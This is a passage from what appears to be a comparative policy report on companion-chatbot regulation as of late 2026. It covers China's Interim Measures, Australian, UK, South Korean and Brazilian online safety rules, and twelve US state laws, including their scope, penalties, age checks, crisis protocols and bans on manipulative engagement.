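An operator must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one. Article 22 also requires an assessment after major technical changes, when serious risks arise, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The operator submits the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews reports every year and can inspect the operator on site.

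Article 25 requires app stores to check an app's assessment and filings, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that violate the rules. A small developer may therefore have to show its paperwork to an app store even if no regulator contacts it.

A violation that also breaks another law carries that law's penalties. Otherwise, under Article 30, authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the operator refuses to comply or the case is serious, they must order it to stop the service and may add a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. The fine rises to between RMB 100,000 and 200,000 when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

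These are small amounts for a large company. RMB 100,000 is about $15,000, the penalty New York can impose for a single day of violation. Losing the service or its place in the app stores is a much more serious threat. Unlike California's law, the Measures create no private right of action. But the law professor Zhang Li told *Legal Daily* (2026) that users whose personal data is misused can rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

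### What changed between the draft and the final text

The table compares the draft with the final text in City-Yuwa's translation.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction (Art. 2) | Continuous emotional interaction, with listed exclusions (Art. 2) |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the operator notifies a contact (Art. 11) | The operator intervenes and notifies a contact (Art. 13) |
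| Emergency contact or guardian at registration | For minors and older users (Art. 11) | For users generally (Art. 12) |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services under age 14 (Art. 14) |
| Simulated relatives of older users | Prohibited (Art. 13) | No such ban (Art. 15) |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for any interaction data (Art. 15) | Separate consent for interaction data that is sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
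| Pop-up that AI generates the content | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence (Art. 16) | On signs of dependence (Art. 18) |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause (Art. 17) | Reminder to watch the time, every two hours (Art. 18) |
| Easy exit | For "emotional companionship" services (Art. 18) | For all covered services (Art. 19) |
| Fines set by the text itself | None (Art. 29) | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 (Art. 30) |

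The narrower scope addresses Singer and Sheehan's concern in February that the draft's definition, like California's, could cover almost any chatbot. They doubted that regulators would impose such strict duties on the whole industry while China was trying to stay competitive in AI.

The human takeover rule would have required large services to keep staff ready to enter conversations at any hour. According to Singer and Sheehan, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final text still requires help but leaves its form to the operator. This avoids that intrusion, but it may leave a user in danger dealing only with software until a relative calls.

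Without the ban on simulated relatives, an operator may offer a widow a companion that speaks like her late husband, or a lonely father one that imitates a son who never calls. Some older people may find this comforting, and the ban would have denied them a choice that younger adults kept. But a simulated son could easily persuade a parent to send money, and only the general bans on manipulation and dependence now guard against that. Separate draft rules on digital humans would regulate the use of dead people's likenesses, according to Duan and colleagues.

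The change on training data helps companies most. Nearly all consumer AI products in China train on users' conversations by default and let users opt out, as Geopolitechs explains. The draft would have reversed this default for companion AI and made such data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan correctly predicted that regulators would soften the provision.

The final rule may still be a burden on operators, because people tell companions about their illnesses, debts and sex lives. An operator has to separate out the sensitive passages or ask every user for consent. Duan and colleagues expect that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. Zhang Li told *Legal Daily* that a general clause in the terms of service is not enough for training, and companies must ask for this consent separately and prominently.

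Article 16 also lets users copy and delete their chat histories. The draft had given guardians the right to have a minor's history deleted. Geopolitechs described a 16-year-old who has confided in a companion for years and loses every conversation because a parent emails the platform. The final Measures omit this right, though they still let parents receive alerts and see how their child uses the service.

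Some of the less visible changes weaken oversight of dependence. The draft required operators to assess how dependent users were, and its safety assessments had to cover compliance with nearly all the service rules, including those on dependence. The final text drops both requirements. Its assessment covers crisis response, usage time and protections for minors and older users, among other things. Just Security notes that dependence appears only indirectly, for example through the data on usage time. A regulator could receive a complete report and learn little about dependence, the harm the Measures were written to prevent.

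### Political control in the same text

The first ban in Article 8 concerns politics, not companionship. It prohibits content that endangers national security or honor, incites subversion, promotes separatism or "historical nihilism" (the official term for challenging the Communist Party's version of history), or violates socialist core values. The second ban is on encouraging suicide, and the fifth is on flattery. China Daily's report on the official release also lists the political bans before the protections for minors and older people.

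The list of banned content grew between the draft and the final text. The draft's bans covered national security, ethnic unity, illegal religious activity and rumors, but didn't mention subversion, terrorism or historical nihilism. The draft's bans also applied to people "using" a companion, while the final article applies only to providing the service. Companies already had similar political duties, since the 2023 generative AI regulation required model outputs to uphold socialist core values.

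The operator has to watch conversations for signs of suicide risk and dependence, keep logs and know who its users are. The same systems can keep a companion away from forbidden political subjects, so it may change the subject when a user brings up a relative's arrest at a protest. Because one instrument covers both emotional harm and political content, with the same penalties for each, outsiders can't tell which one a regulator acted on if it suspends an app without giving detailed reasons.

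*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the draft with the New York and California laws and presents building values into design as the strength of the Chinese approach. It argues that US law treats a companion as a neutral tool and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China recognizes that users are vulnerable and protects them within their social relationships. Its description of US law is fair for what the 2025 laws offer adults, but it fits California's later SB 1119 less well, because that law restricts praise, memory and claims of emotion when the user is a child. The values that Chinese operators must build in also include the political ones, which protect the state rather than the user.

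### Disputes over vague terms

The most common criticism concerns the term "emotional interaction," which neither version defines precisely. Dong and Wang argue that the final wording is still so abstract that it could cover low-risk services and spread regulators' attention too thin. According to Just Security, the text leaves much of the judgment to operators.

According to Singer and Sheehan, Hong Yanqing, a member of the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, suggested during the consultation that the term be made more precise by requiring a system to meet two of three criteria: it actively recognizes emotions, the results influence its replies, and it shows a structured empathetic style. The test applies to what a product does in a given conversation, so it could cover a general-purpose chatbot only when the chatbot behaves like a companion. But an assistant that detects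 a customer's frustration and softens its tone would already meet two criteria. The word "continuous" in the final text would have to exclude such cases.

Dong and Wang would instead ask whether the interaction continues over time, responds to a particular person's history, goes beyond the task to offer comfort, and serves mainly to build a relationship. They would limit the Measures to products whose "main function or feature" is to create or maintain an emotional relationship. Zhang Ying (2026) argues on the news site Huxiu that rules that sort products by type miss part of the danger, because people become emotionally dependent on general-purpose chatbots too. The same objection could be made to Dong and Wang's definition and to others based on purpose.

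The existing text partly answers Zhang, because its exclusions depend on whether a product lacks continuous emotional interaction, not on its label. The largest platforms removed user-made characters from their general-purpose apps around the time the Measures took effect, which suggests they also saw a risk for those apps.

Zhang also asks how anyone will enforce the bans on inducing dependence and on catering excessively to users. One user may need encouragement that would be harmful flattery for another, and the Measures contain no scale for telling encouragement from flattery. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, acknowledges the need for more detailed measures and supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily.

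China's earlier generative AI regulation also set broad requirements, and a technical document several months later explained how to test training data and outputs. The standards committee called for submissions for a companion AI standard while the draft was under revision. Singer and Sheehan see an advantage in rules that technical experts can update, but warn that this approach can also produce vague regulations with overly prescriptive compliance requirements.

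The final text also leaves unclear who must comply. The draft defined a provider as any organization or individual that uses AI to offer a humanlike interaction service, but the final text dropped the definition. Dong and Wang point out that a companion app often runs on another company's model, and that the duties on training data seem to fit the model's developer better than the app's operator. They propose holding developers responsible for a companion app only to the extent that they know about the use and can control it. This would spare a developer that only sells access to a general model, but not one that knowingly keeps supplying an app that harms its users.

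They also criticize the Measures for identifying vulnerable users by age alone. A 35-year-old with severe depression gets the same crisis protections as every other user, but none of the additional care owed to a healthy 70-year-old. Dong and Wang propose that operators assess users' mental state before unlocking highly immersive features, much as financial firms check whether an investment suits a customer. They accept that this involves sensitive health data and say operators should generally not exclude anyone based on the result. But they also propose requiring users with mental health problems to get a designated contact's consent for emotional companionship, which would let that contact block their access.

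Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, told Economic Information Daily that the Measures will push operators away from maximizing immersion and toward healthier forms of interaction. The bans on inducing dependence and on making addiction a goal are consistent with that prediction. But a company that earns more when people talk longer still has a reason to do only the minimum required, and adding reminders and an exit button is much easier than building a less flattering character.

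## Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil

None of these four countries has a statute devoted to companion AI. Australia, the United Kingdom and Brazil regulate it through online safety laws that cover many kinds of digital service, and South Korea regulates it through a general AI law. The table shows the rules in force in late 2026.

| Country | Design behaviors affected | Users protected | Regulator | Maximum fine |
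|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sexual role-play, self-harm content, response to a crisis | Children | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |
| United Kingdom | Pornographic content on any chatbot; other illegal or harmful content only on some | Mainly children; everyone for illegal content | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Passing as human | Everyone | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
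| Brazil | Sexual role-play | Under-18s | ANPD, the data protection agency | R$50 million per violation |

### Australia: codes for content, notices for companies

In Australia the industry drafts codes of practice for online services. The codes become enforceable if the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers them. In April 2025 Commissioner Julie Inman Grant told the industry that its first drafts were too weak. eSafety said the drafts relied on parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, and did too little about companions that simulate sexualized interactions with children.

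Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered six revised codes in September 2025. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* refers to allegations that companion chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. Since March 2026, companion chatbots, search engines, app stores and games have had to take "meaningful steps" to keep age-inappropriate content from children, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

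The duties depend on the product. High-risk chatbots must check users' ages, while general-purpose chatbots must have controls that block sexual and self-harm conversations, according to Particle's *Australia Registers Enforceable Online Safety Codes Targeting AI Chatbots and Harmful Content*. A 14-year-old can therefore use a general-purpose assistant without an age check, but the assistant should refuse to take part in a sexual story. The codes also require crisis and mental health information (eSafety, 2026), which is closer to the referrals in New York and California than to China's duty to notify an emergency contact.

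Operators choose their own method of age assurance, but asking users to state their age is not enough. Operators don't have to ask for government ID or share user information with the government, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) gives photo ID, AI age estimation and credit card checks as examples of methods.

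The regulator looks for systemic failures and doesn't pursue individual cases in which a child saw something unsuitable. The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies when a company breaches a direction to comply, so a company can avoid the penalty by fixing the problem when the regulator directs it to.

eSafety began to question companion companies before the codes took effect. On October 16, 2025 it sent legal notices to the operators of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children between July and September, as eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* records. The questions concerned the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's statement of what online services should do to keep users safe. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, point out that companies have an enforceable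 duty to answer. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* puts the penalty for not complying at up to A$825,000 a day.

The answers showed that Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated moderation staff, did not test adequately for misuse, and did not report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

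By March 2026, all four companies had made or promised changes. eSafety reported that Character.AI had introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia, Chai had limited its companions to subscribers, and Nomi had committed to further age assurance. The notices probably contributed to these changes, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States.

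These measures all limit who can use the companion, but as eSafety describes them, none changes how it treats the remaining users. Chai's subscription is also a weak barrier, because a teenager with access to a payment card can get past it.

### The United Kingdom: which chatbots the law misses

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 predates most public concern about companions. It applies to services on which users share content with each other, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the regulator that enforces the Act, explains that a chatbot escapes it by meeting three conditions together:

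- Users can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users.
- The chatbot doesn't search multiple websites or databases to answer.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

An assistant that searches the web is therefore likely to be covered, as is an app where users publish characters for others to talk to. But a companion that chats privately with one person, using only its model and its notes on earlier conversations, may fall outside the Act. The test has little to do with emotional risk. Adding web search could bring an app under the Act without making it more intimate.

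The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. But the Act's duties apply to illegal content and content harmful to children, such as encouragement of eating disorders, and don't cover a chatbot's pleas not to log off.

The rules on pornography cover more chatbots, including those that offer no search and no contact with other users. In January 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Novi, a companion provider, had "highly effective" age checks on the site joi.com. Ofcom still listed the case as open in June. Novi's service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom's description of these rules mentions images, video and audio but not text, so purely written sexual role-play seems to fall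 outside them.

The gap became a political problem when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized fake images of women and children. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where users shared such images, but decided in early February not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app. CREATe, a research center on copyright and technology, attributes that decision to the Act's definitions.

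Later that month Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content, as DW reported. To do this, the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers later change any provision of the Act "in relation to illegal AI-generated content," according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

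The Crime and Policing Act, which contains the UK's chatbot measures, became law on April 29, 2026. Chatbots were still only "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Members of Parliament had rejected a tougher proposal that would have made developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. In July, the government still described chatbots' exclusion from the rules as a loophole that it would close.

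### British plans for children

A separate set of British measures concerns children and deals more directly with companion AI. In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) announced that under-18s would be barred from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but users would have to prove that they are adults before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

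Technology secretary Liz Kendall's claim that the UK was the first country to ban sexualized chatbots for under-18s is hard to defend. Australia already required age checks for high-risk chatbots, and China had issued its ban on virtual partners for minors in April.

In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added a second measure, mandatory breaks for all users under 18, partly because of the risk that children become attached to chatbots. Experts will advise on how often the breaks should happen and how long they should last. Specifying a length suggests that the chatbot would stop during the break, whereas California's SB 243 and China's Article 18 require only a reminder. But a teenager could still open another app during the break unless the regulations prevent this.

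In the main survey for the government's consultation, 80% of respondents thought chatbots that mimic friendship pose particular risks, as did 68% of the respondents aged 16 to 21. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't represent the public. In June the department acknowledged "emotionally manipulative design features" but was still studying which features created the greatest risks. It also said the evidence was inconclusive on how chatbots affect children's development and critical thinking.

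In the July plan, the government also promises action on harmful mental health advice. It has not settled on a measure, but it will consider barring children from certain chatbots if other safeguards are not enough. The medicines regulator can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, but a companion can listen to a depressed teenager every night without making such a claim.

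None of the new chatbot duties had a final text by the autumn. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated on September 18, says the government expects the first regulations by the end of the year and expects them to take effect in spring 2027. But the July response says those regulations will cover social media for under-16s. Further regulations are due within a year of that response, so the chatbot breaks may not arrive until well into 2027. Chatbots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt, and the regulations will define the rest.

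Ofcom is collecting evidence. On November 24 it reported that eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)). The same day, it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. Discussion papers create no duties, and Ofcom can act only on harms that the Act covers.

### South Korea: a notice for everyone

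South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), it regulates only "high-impact" AI, the safety of very powerful systems, and transparency for generative AI. An ordinary companion probably isn't high-impact, because that category covers listed fields such as credit scoring. The transparency rules do apply to it, since it generates text.

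South Korea requires operators to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label output that is hard to distinguish from reality, according to Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The EU's AI Act also relies on disclosure. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the South Korean duty falls on the company that offers the product to users, not on the developer of the underlying model. The duty does not apply when the use of AI is already obvious. An app called "AI Girlfriend" might therefore need no notice, much as an openly artificial character may need none for adults in California.

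The Act protects users of every age and covers conduct abroad that affects people in South Korea. Foreign operators whose revenue or user numbers exceed certain thresholds must appoint a local representative, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). But the Act's notice requirement does not regulate the rest of the conversation, so a companion can disclose that it is an AI and then beg the user to stay.

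Enforcement of South Korea's notice requirement is limited for now, because the Ministry of Science and ICT is generally deferring investigations and fines until at least January 2027. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, notes an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life, so a suicide linked to a companion could prompt an investigation during the grace period. The transparency rules would give investigators a reason to ask whether the user knew the companion was an AI, but not whether it responded properly to a suicidal message.

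### Brazil: explicit chat as pornography

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, known as ECA Digital, became law on September 17, 2025 and took effect in March 2026. Article 1 covers every digital product or service aimed at children and adolescents or likely to be used by them, wherever its operator is located (Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025)). A US companion company with no office in Brazil can fall under the law if Brazilian teenagers are likely to use its app. Lawyers dispute how far China's Interim Measures apply to foreign operators, so the Brazilian law is clearer on this point.

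The most specific rule for chatbots is in Article 16 of the decree that implements Brazil's ECA Digital. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026), the article classifies AI systems that allow sexually explicit interaction as pornographic content. Services must hide or blur such content by default until they have verified the user's age, and a user's own statement of age is not enough.

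That rule suits videos better than conversations, because a site can blur a clip it already has, whereas a sexual reply doesn't exist until the user asks for it. To comply, an operator would probably have to block explicit role-play for unverified users and filter replies that move toward it. The decree's wording, unlike that of the British pornography rules, is based on the interaction, so it appears to include text.

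The law also imposes broader duties on parental supervision and age assurance, which the ANPD oversees, according to the Brazilian government's *Eca Digital (English)* (2026). Legalmondo's *Brazil's New Digital Child Protection Law* (2026) says the law covers AI tools and describes a proactive duty of care toward minors, with safety built into the design. The ANPD could interpret this general duty as forbidding a companion that makes children dependent on it, whereas China's Article 8 bans the practice outright.

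### Why attachment slips through

Online safety law developed to restrict harmful material. A regulator identifies a category, such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, and requires companies to remove it or keep children away from it. This approach works fairly well for sexual role-play, because a reviewer can recognize it from the conversation itself and an age check can keep children out.

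These countries' rules would do little to stop a companion from encouraging emotional attachment. For example, a companion might tell a 15-year-old every evening that it missed her and that nobody else understands her. Because the messages contain nothing sexual, illegal or related to self-harm, neither Australia's rules on sexual and self-harm content nor Brazil's decree would cover them. In South Korea she would be entitled to a notice that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows. The breaks planned in the United Kingdom would interrupt her, but the companion could say the same things when she came back. If she were 25, the age-based protections would not apply.

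Regulators have reasons to start with content. Sexual and self-harm material is easier to define than emotional tone, and a single exchange involving it can cause severe harm. Rules on emotional tone could also penalize ordinary kindness, such as a language tutor's encouragement.

The British plans show how difficult it is to define which features to restrict. Kendall spoke in June of restricting "intimate functionalities," but the law firm CMS (2026) points out that the published statement covers only features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction." A character that says "I love you" and asks a child to keep their relationship secret is intimate without being sexually explicit. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* recommends that regulators borrow from a June 2026 standard by the engineering association IEEE on AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship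 with its user. The article's author chaired the group that wrote the standard and so has a stake in the recommendation. But the recommendation does address a real gap, since Ofcom cannot enforce a limit on intimacy until someone has written down which features count.

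## The other US state laws of 2026

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The number still appears to be twelve in early December, because the laws that followed in the autumn came from California and New York, which were already among the twelve. More states may join them soon. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), and Michigan's SB 760 has passed one chamber.

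The other ten states are Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All ten laws require a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is an AI, the two main duties in the New York and California laws. Most of their additional rules protect minors, but Rhode Island's law has no special rules for minors. It stays close to New York's, with the same maximum penalty of $15,000 a day.

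### Which chatbots the laws cover

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate almost any public chatbot that talks like a person, whether or not it forms a relationship with the user. Colorado's act applies to a service that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications," according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*. Washington and Connecticut, like California, look at whether a system can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island follow New York and cover only systems with all three features on its list: memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue.

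This grouping comes from Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tobey and colleagues place Connecticut's law among the broadest, but Morrison Foerster, in *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), reads the state's definition as requiring the ability to sustain a relationship.

Colorado's definition would cover a website where visitors chat with an invented stranger who forgets them when they leave, unless an exemption applied. Washington's would not, because no relationship carries over. A general-purpose assistant with memory probably meets Washington's definition. In Oregon, the answer depends on whether the assistant asks about the user's feelings unprompted, a requirement that Eichen and Leong expect to exclude many systems.

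Under Washington's law, a customer service bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and its replies are likely to elicit emotional responses. This settles whether the exemption covers a hotel concierge bot that guests grow fond of, a question California's law left open.

The table gives the start date, enforcer and penalty for each law, as Eichen and Leong list them.

| State | In effect | Who enforces | Penalty or damages |
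|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Jan. 1, 2027 | Attorney general | $5,000 per violation, with each output counted separately |
| Connecticut | Jan. 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $5,000 per willful violation |
| Georgia | July 1, 2027 | Attorney general | $10,000 per knowing violation, counted per user and day |
| Hawaii | Already in effect | Attorney general | $500 to $10,000 per violation and day |
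| Idaho, Iowa | July 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, up to $500,000 per operator |
| Nebraska | July 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Actual damages plus at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
| Oregon | Jan. 1, 2027 | Injured individuals | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Rhode Island | Jan. 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
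| Washington | Jan. 1, 2027 | Attorney general and injured individuals | Up to $7,500 per violation; individuals can recover actual damages, and courts can add up to $25,000 |

How a state counts violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. In Colorado, 200 unlawful replies in one evening could in theory cost an operator $1 million. Idaho could collect at most $500,000 from the same operator for all its violations.

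### Washington's rule against claiming to be human

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require operators to take "reasonable measures to prohibit and prevent AI companion chatbots from claiming to be human." The same duty applies to "any output that refutes or conflicts with the disclosure" that the chatbot is artificial. The duty protects both adults and minors, and it applies even when a user directly asks the chatbot whether it is human.

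New York's Article 47 requires a notice but has no rule against contradicting it. A companion could display the notice and then tell the user that it's only a legal formality and that a real woman is typing. Washington's law would require the operator to take measures against that reply.

Eichen and Leong think operators will have to prevent such claims even in role-play. The text has no exception for fiction, so if an adult asks a companion to play a firefighter just home from a shift, it may keep breaking character. But a claim of emotion, such as "I'm an AI, and I missed you all day," doesn't contradict the disclosure, and Washington lets a companion say it to an adult.

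Tobey and colleagues describe Washington as the only state that extends this duty to every user, but Eichen and Leong find a similar duty in Connecticut. Hawaii's version covers only users who are seeking or receiving help in a crisis.

### Keeping minors in the conversation

California dropped limits on unpredictable rewards from SB 243, but Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska now restrict them for minors. Their laws cover points and similar rewards given at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. These clauses suit games better than companions, which hold a user's attention mainly through what they say.

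Washington's law addresses the conversation itself. Operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The statute lists eight:

- prompting the minor to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- mimicking a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
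- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

This list includes flattery, unprompted contact and resistance when a user tries to leave, none of which SB 243 restricts. It does not include memory or session length. The words "designed to" may also weaken the rule on praise, because a model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter them even if no one intended it to.

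The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also restricts appeals to guilt when a minor tries to leave. It covers rewards and affirmations "on a variable schedule or otherwise," so a predictable daily compliment could count if its purpose is to keep the minor talking. Another clause lists claims of sentience, simulated emotional dependence and romantic interest as examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human. An operator could therefore argue that a companion clearly labeled as AI may tell a 14-year-old that it can't live without her, since nobody would mistake it for a person. A court might instead treat every item on the list as prohibited in itself.

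Washington bars "suggestive dialogue" with minors as well as explicit material, so its law covers written sexual role-play, which California's SB 243 does not. Oregon keeps California's focus on visual material but adds sexual innuendo to its list of examples. Georgia gives parents the most control, requiring that they be able to limit notifications and switch off the features that simulate a relationship.

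These protections for children depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. Washington's limits apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. Oregon requires only that the operator "has reason to believe" the user is a minor. If a user keeps mentioning eighth-grade homework, an operator in Washington could still say it didn't know the user was a minor, but one in Oregon would have trouble denying that it had reason to believe it.

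### Connecticut's test of foreseeable harm

Connecticut enacted its companion rules on May 27 as part of a broad AI law, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. An operator may not provide a companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable that" the companion "is capable of" any of a list of harms (DLA Piper, 2026). These include encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence or disordered eating. Tobey and colleagues note that the list also includes offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions, and they consider it broader than any other state's.

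Connecticut's test is close to the one in AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, but somewhat milder. Under AB 1064, doubt would have counted against the operator. In Connecticut, the attorney general would probably have to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Families cannot sue, and the civil penalty applies only to willful violations.

As under AB 1064, however, operators can't rule out every harmful reply. The standard may discourage careful testing, because an operator that runs a million trial conversations and finds one harmful reply has created evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Read strictly, the law would keep minors off every companion, including general-purpose assistants that meet the definition. Under a more lenient reading, it would keep them off only those likely to cause serious harm despite the operator's safeguards, but the quoted words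 refer to capability, not likelihood.

### Oregon's second step in a crisis

A chatbot can meet California's referral requirement by showing a hotline number each time a user mentions suicide, even if the user keeps ignoring it. Oregon requires a protocol that uses "clinical best practices and expertise" to establish how the companion "provides additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts after a referral.

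Oregon's law doesn't specify what form the intervention must take. The companion might ask whether the user is safe, suggest calling a friend or hand the conversation to a trained person. Unlike China's Article 13, the law doesn't require the operator to notify anyone.

Connecticut uses the same clinical standard but its law doesn't define it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Colorado and Georgia require escalation when the signs of crisis are repeated or severe. Four of the ten states (Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon) also call for evidence-based detection methods. Eichen and Leong think this rules out simple keyword filters, which would miss a user who writes that everyone will be better off next week.

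### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska prohibit chatbots from representing that they provide professional mental health care. Eichen and Leong see these bans as a reaction to lawsuits over characters that presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Colorado's ban also covers the services of other health professionals, lawyers and dietitians. Operators there may not state that a chatbot's output is "provided by, endorsed by, or equivalent to" the services of such a professional.

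The six bans concern how a chatbot presents itself. A character that claims to be a psychologist would break them, but one that calls itself a good listener could discuss a user's depression every night without doing so. Connecticut's rule on minors is stricter in this respect because it concerns the service offered, whatever the character's title. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with separate laws on mental health chatbots.

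### Estimating a user's age

Colorado requires operators to use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate the age of every account holder and user. Georgia requires an age check only for features that can generate sexually explicit material. Operators must establish that a user is not a minor before opening those features.

Colorado's broader duty makes its protections for minors much harder to avoid, but it also applies to every adult who uses a covered chatbot. The state is still writing the rules that will largely determine how intrusive the checks are.

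### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's chatbot act doesn't require the attorney general to write rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the office decided operators needed clearer instructions. The office published a draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on August 11.

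The August draft would bar operators from relying only on self-declared age or making government ID the only way to prove age. Operators would have to revise their age estimates as new signals appear, including what users say. Someone who often talks about high school would count as a probable minor even if an app store had marked the account as adult. This would catch many children who lie about their age, but operators would have to search intimate conversations for clues.

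The draft also clarifies two phrases in the act that parents consider too weak. The act requires "technically feasible measures" against sexual content for minors and "reasonable measures" against other harms. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in October, parents from the group Blue Rising asked for a stronger law and appeared with Attorney General Phil Weiser. Under the draft, the state would consider whether competitors already use a safeguard, and whether the operator could have changed the service substantially or kept it off the market. An operator that called a safeguard infeasible would have to explain why it launched the product without that safeguard.

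The draft asks whether operators use realistic scenarios involving minors to test their safeguards against "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports." The scenarios include a chatbot that asks a child to keep their conversations secret, claims to understand the child as nobody else can, or uses loneliness and guilt to prolong a chat. Colorado's statute is less detailed than Washington's, but the draft would bring Colorado's requirements close to Washington's.

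The act gives minors control over whether the service retains information from earlier sessions. The draft would go further by turning that retention off by default, along with the use of minors' data for training. A 15-year-old could turn retention back on, whereas under California's SB 1119 only a parent can.

The annual report may be the most useful part of Colorado's draft. Operators would have to report the number of crisis referrals, which California will also collect, as well as the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that involved a real risk of suicide or self-harm. They would also report how often they mistook minors for adults and how often sexual content reached minors. The draft has a clear mistake in its dates, since the first report is due by July 1, 2027 but must cover all of that year.

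The state may struggle to use this information. In its July fiscal note, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) projects no additional spending or staff for the act, so the attorney general's office will have to read the reports and pursue violations with the people it already has.

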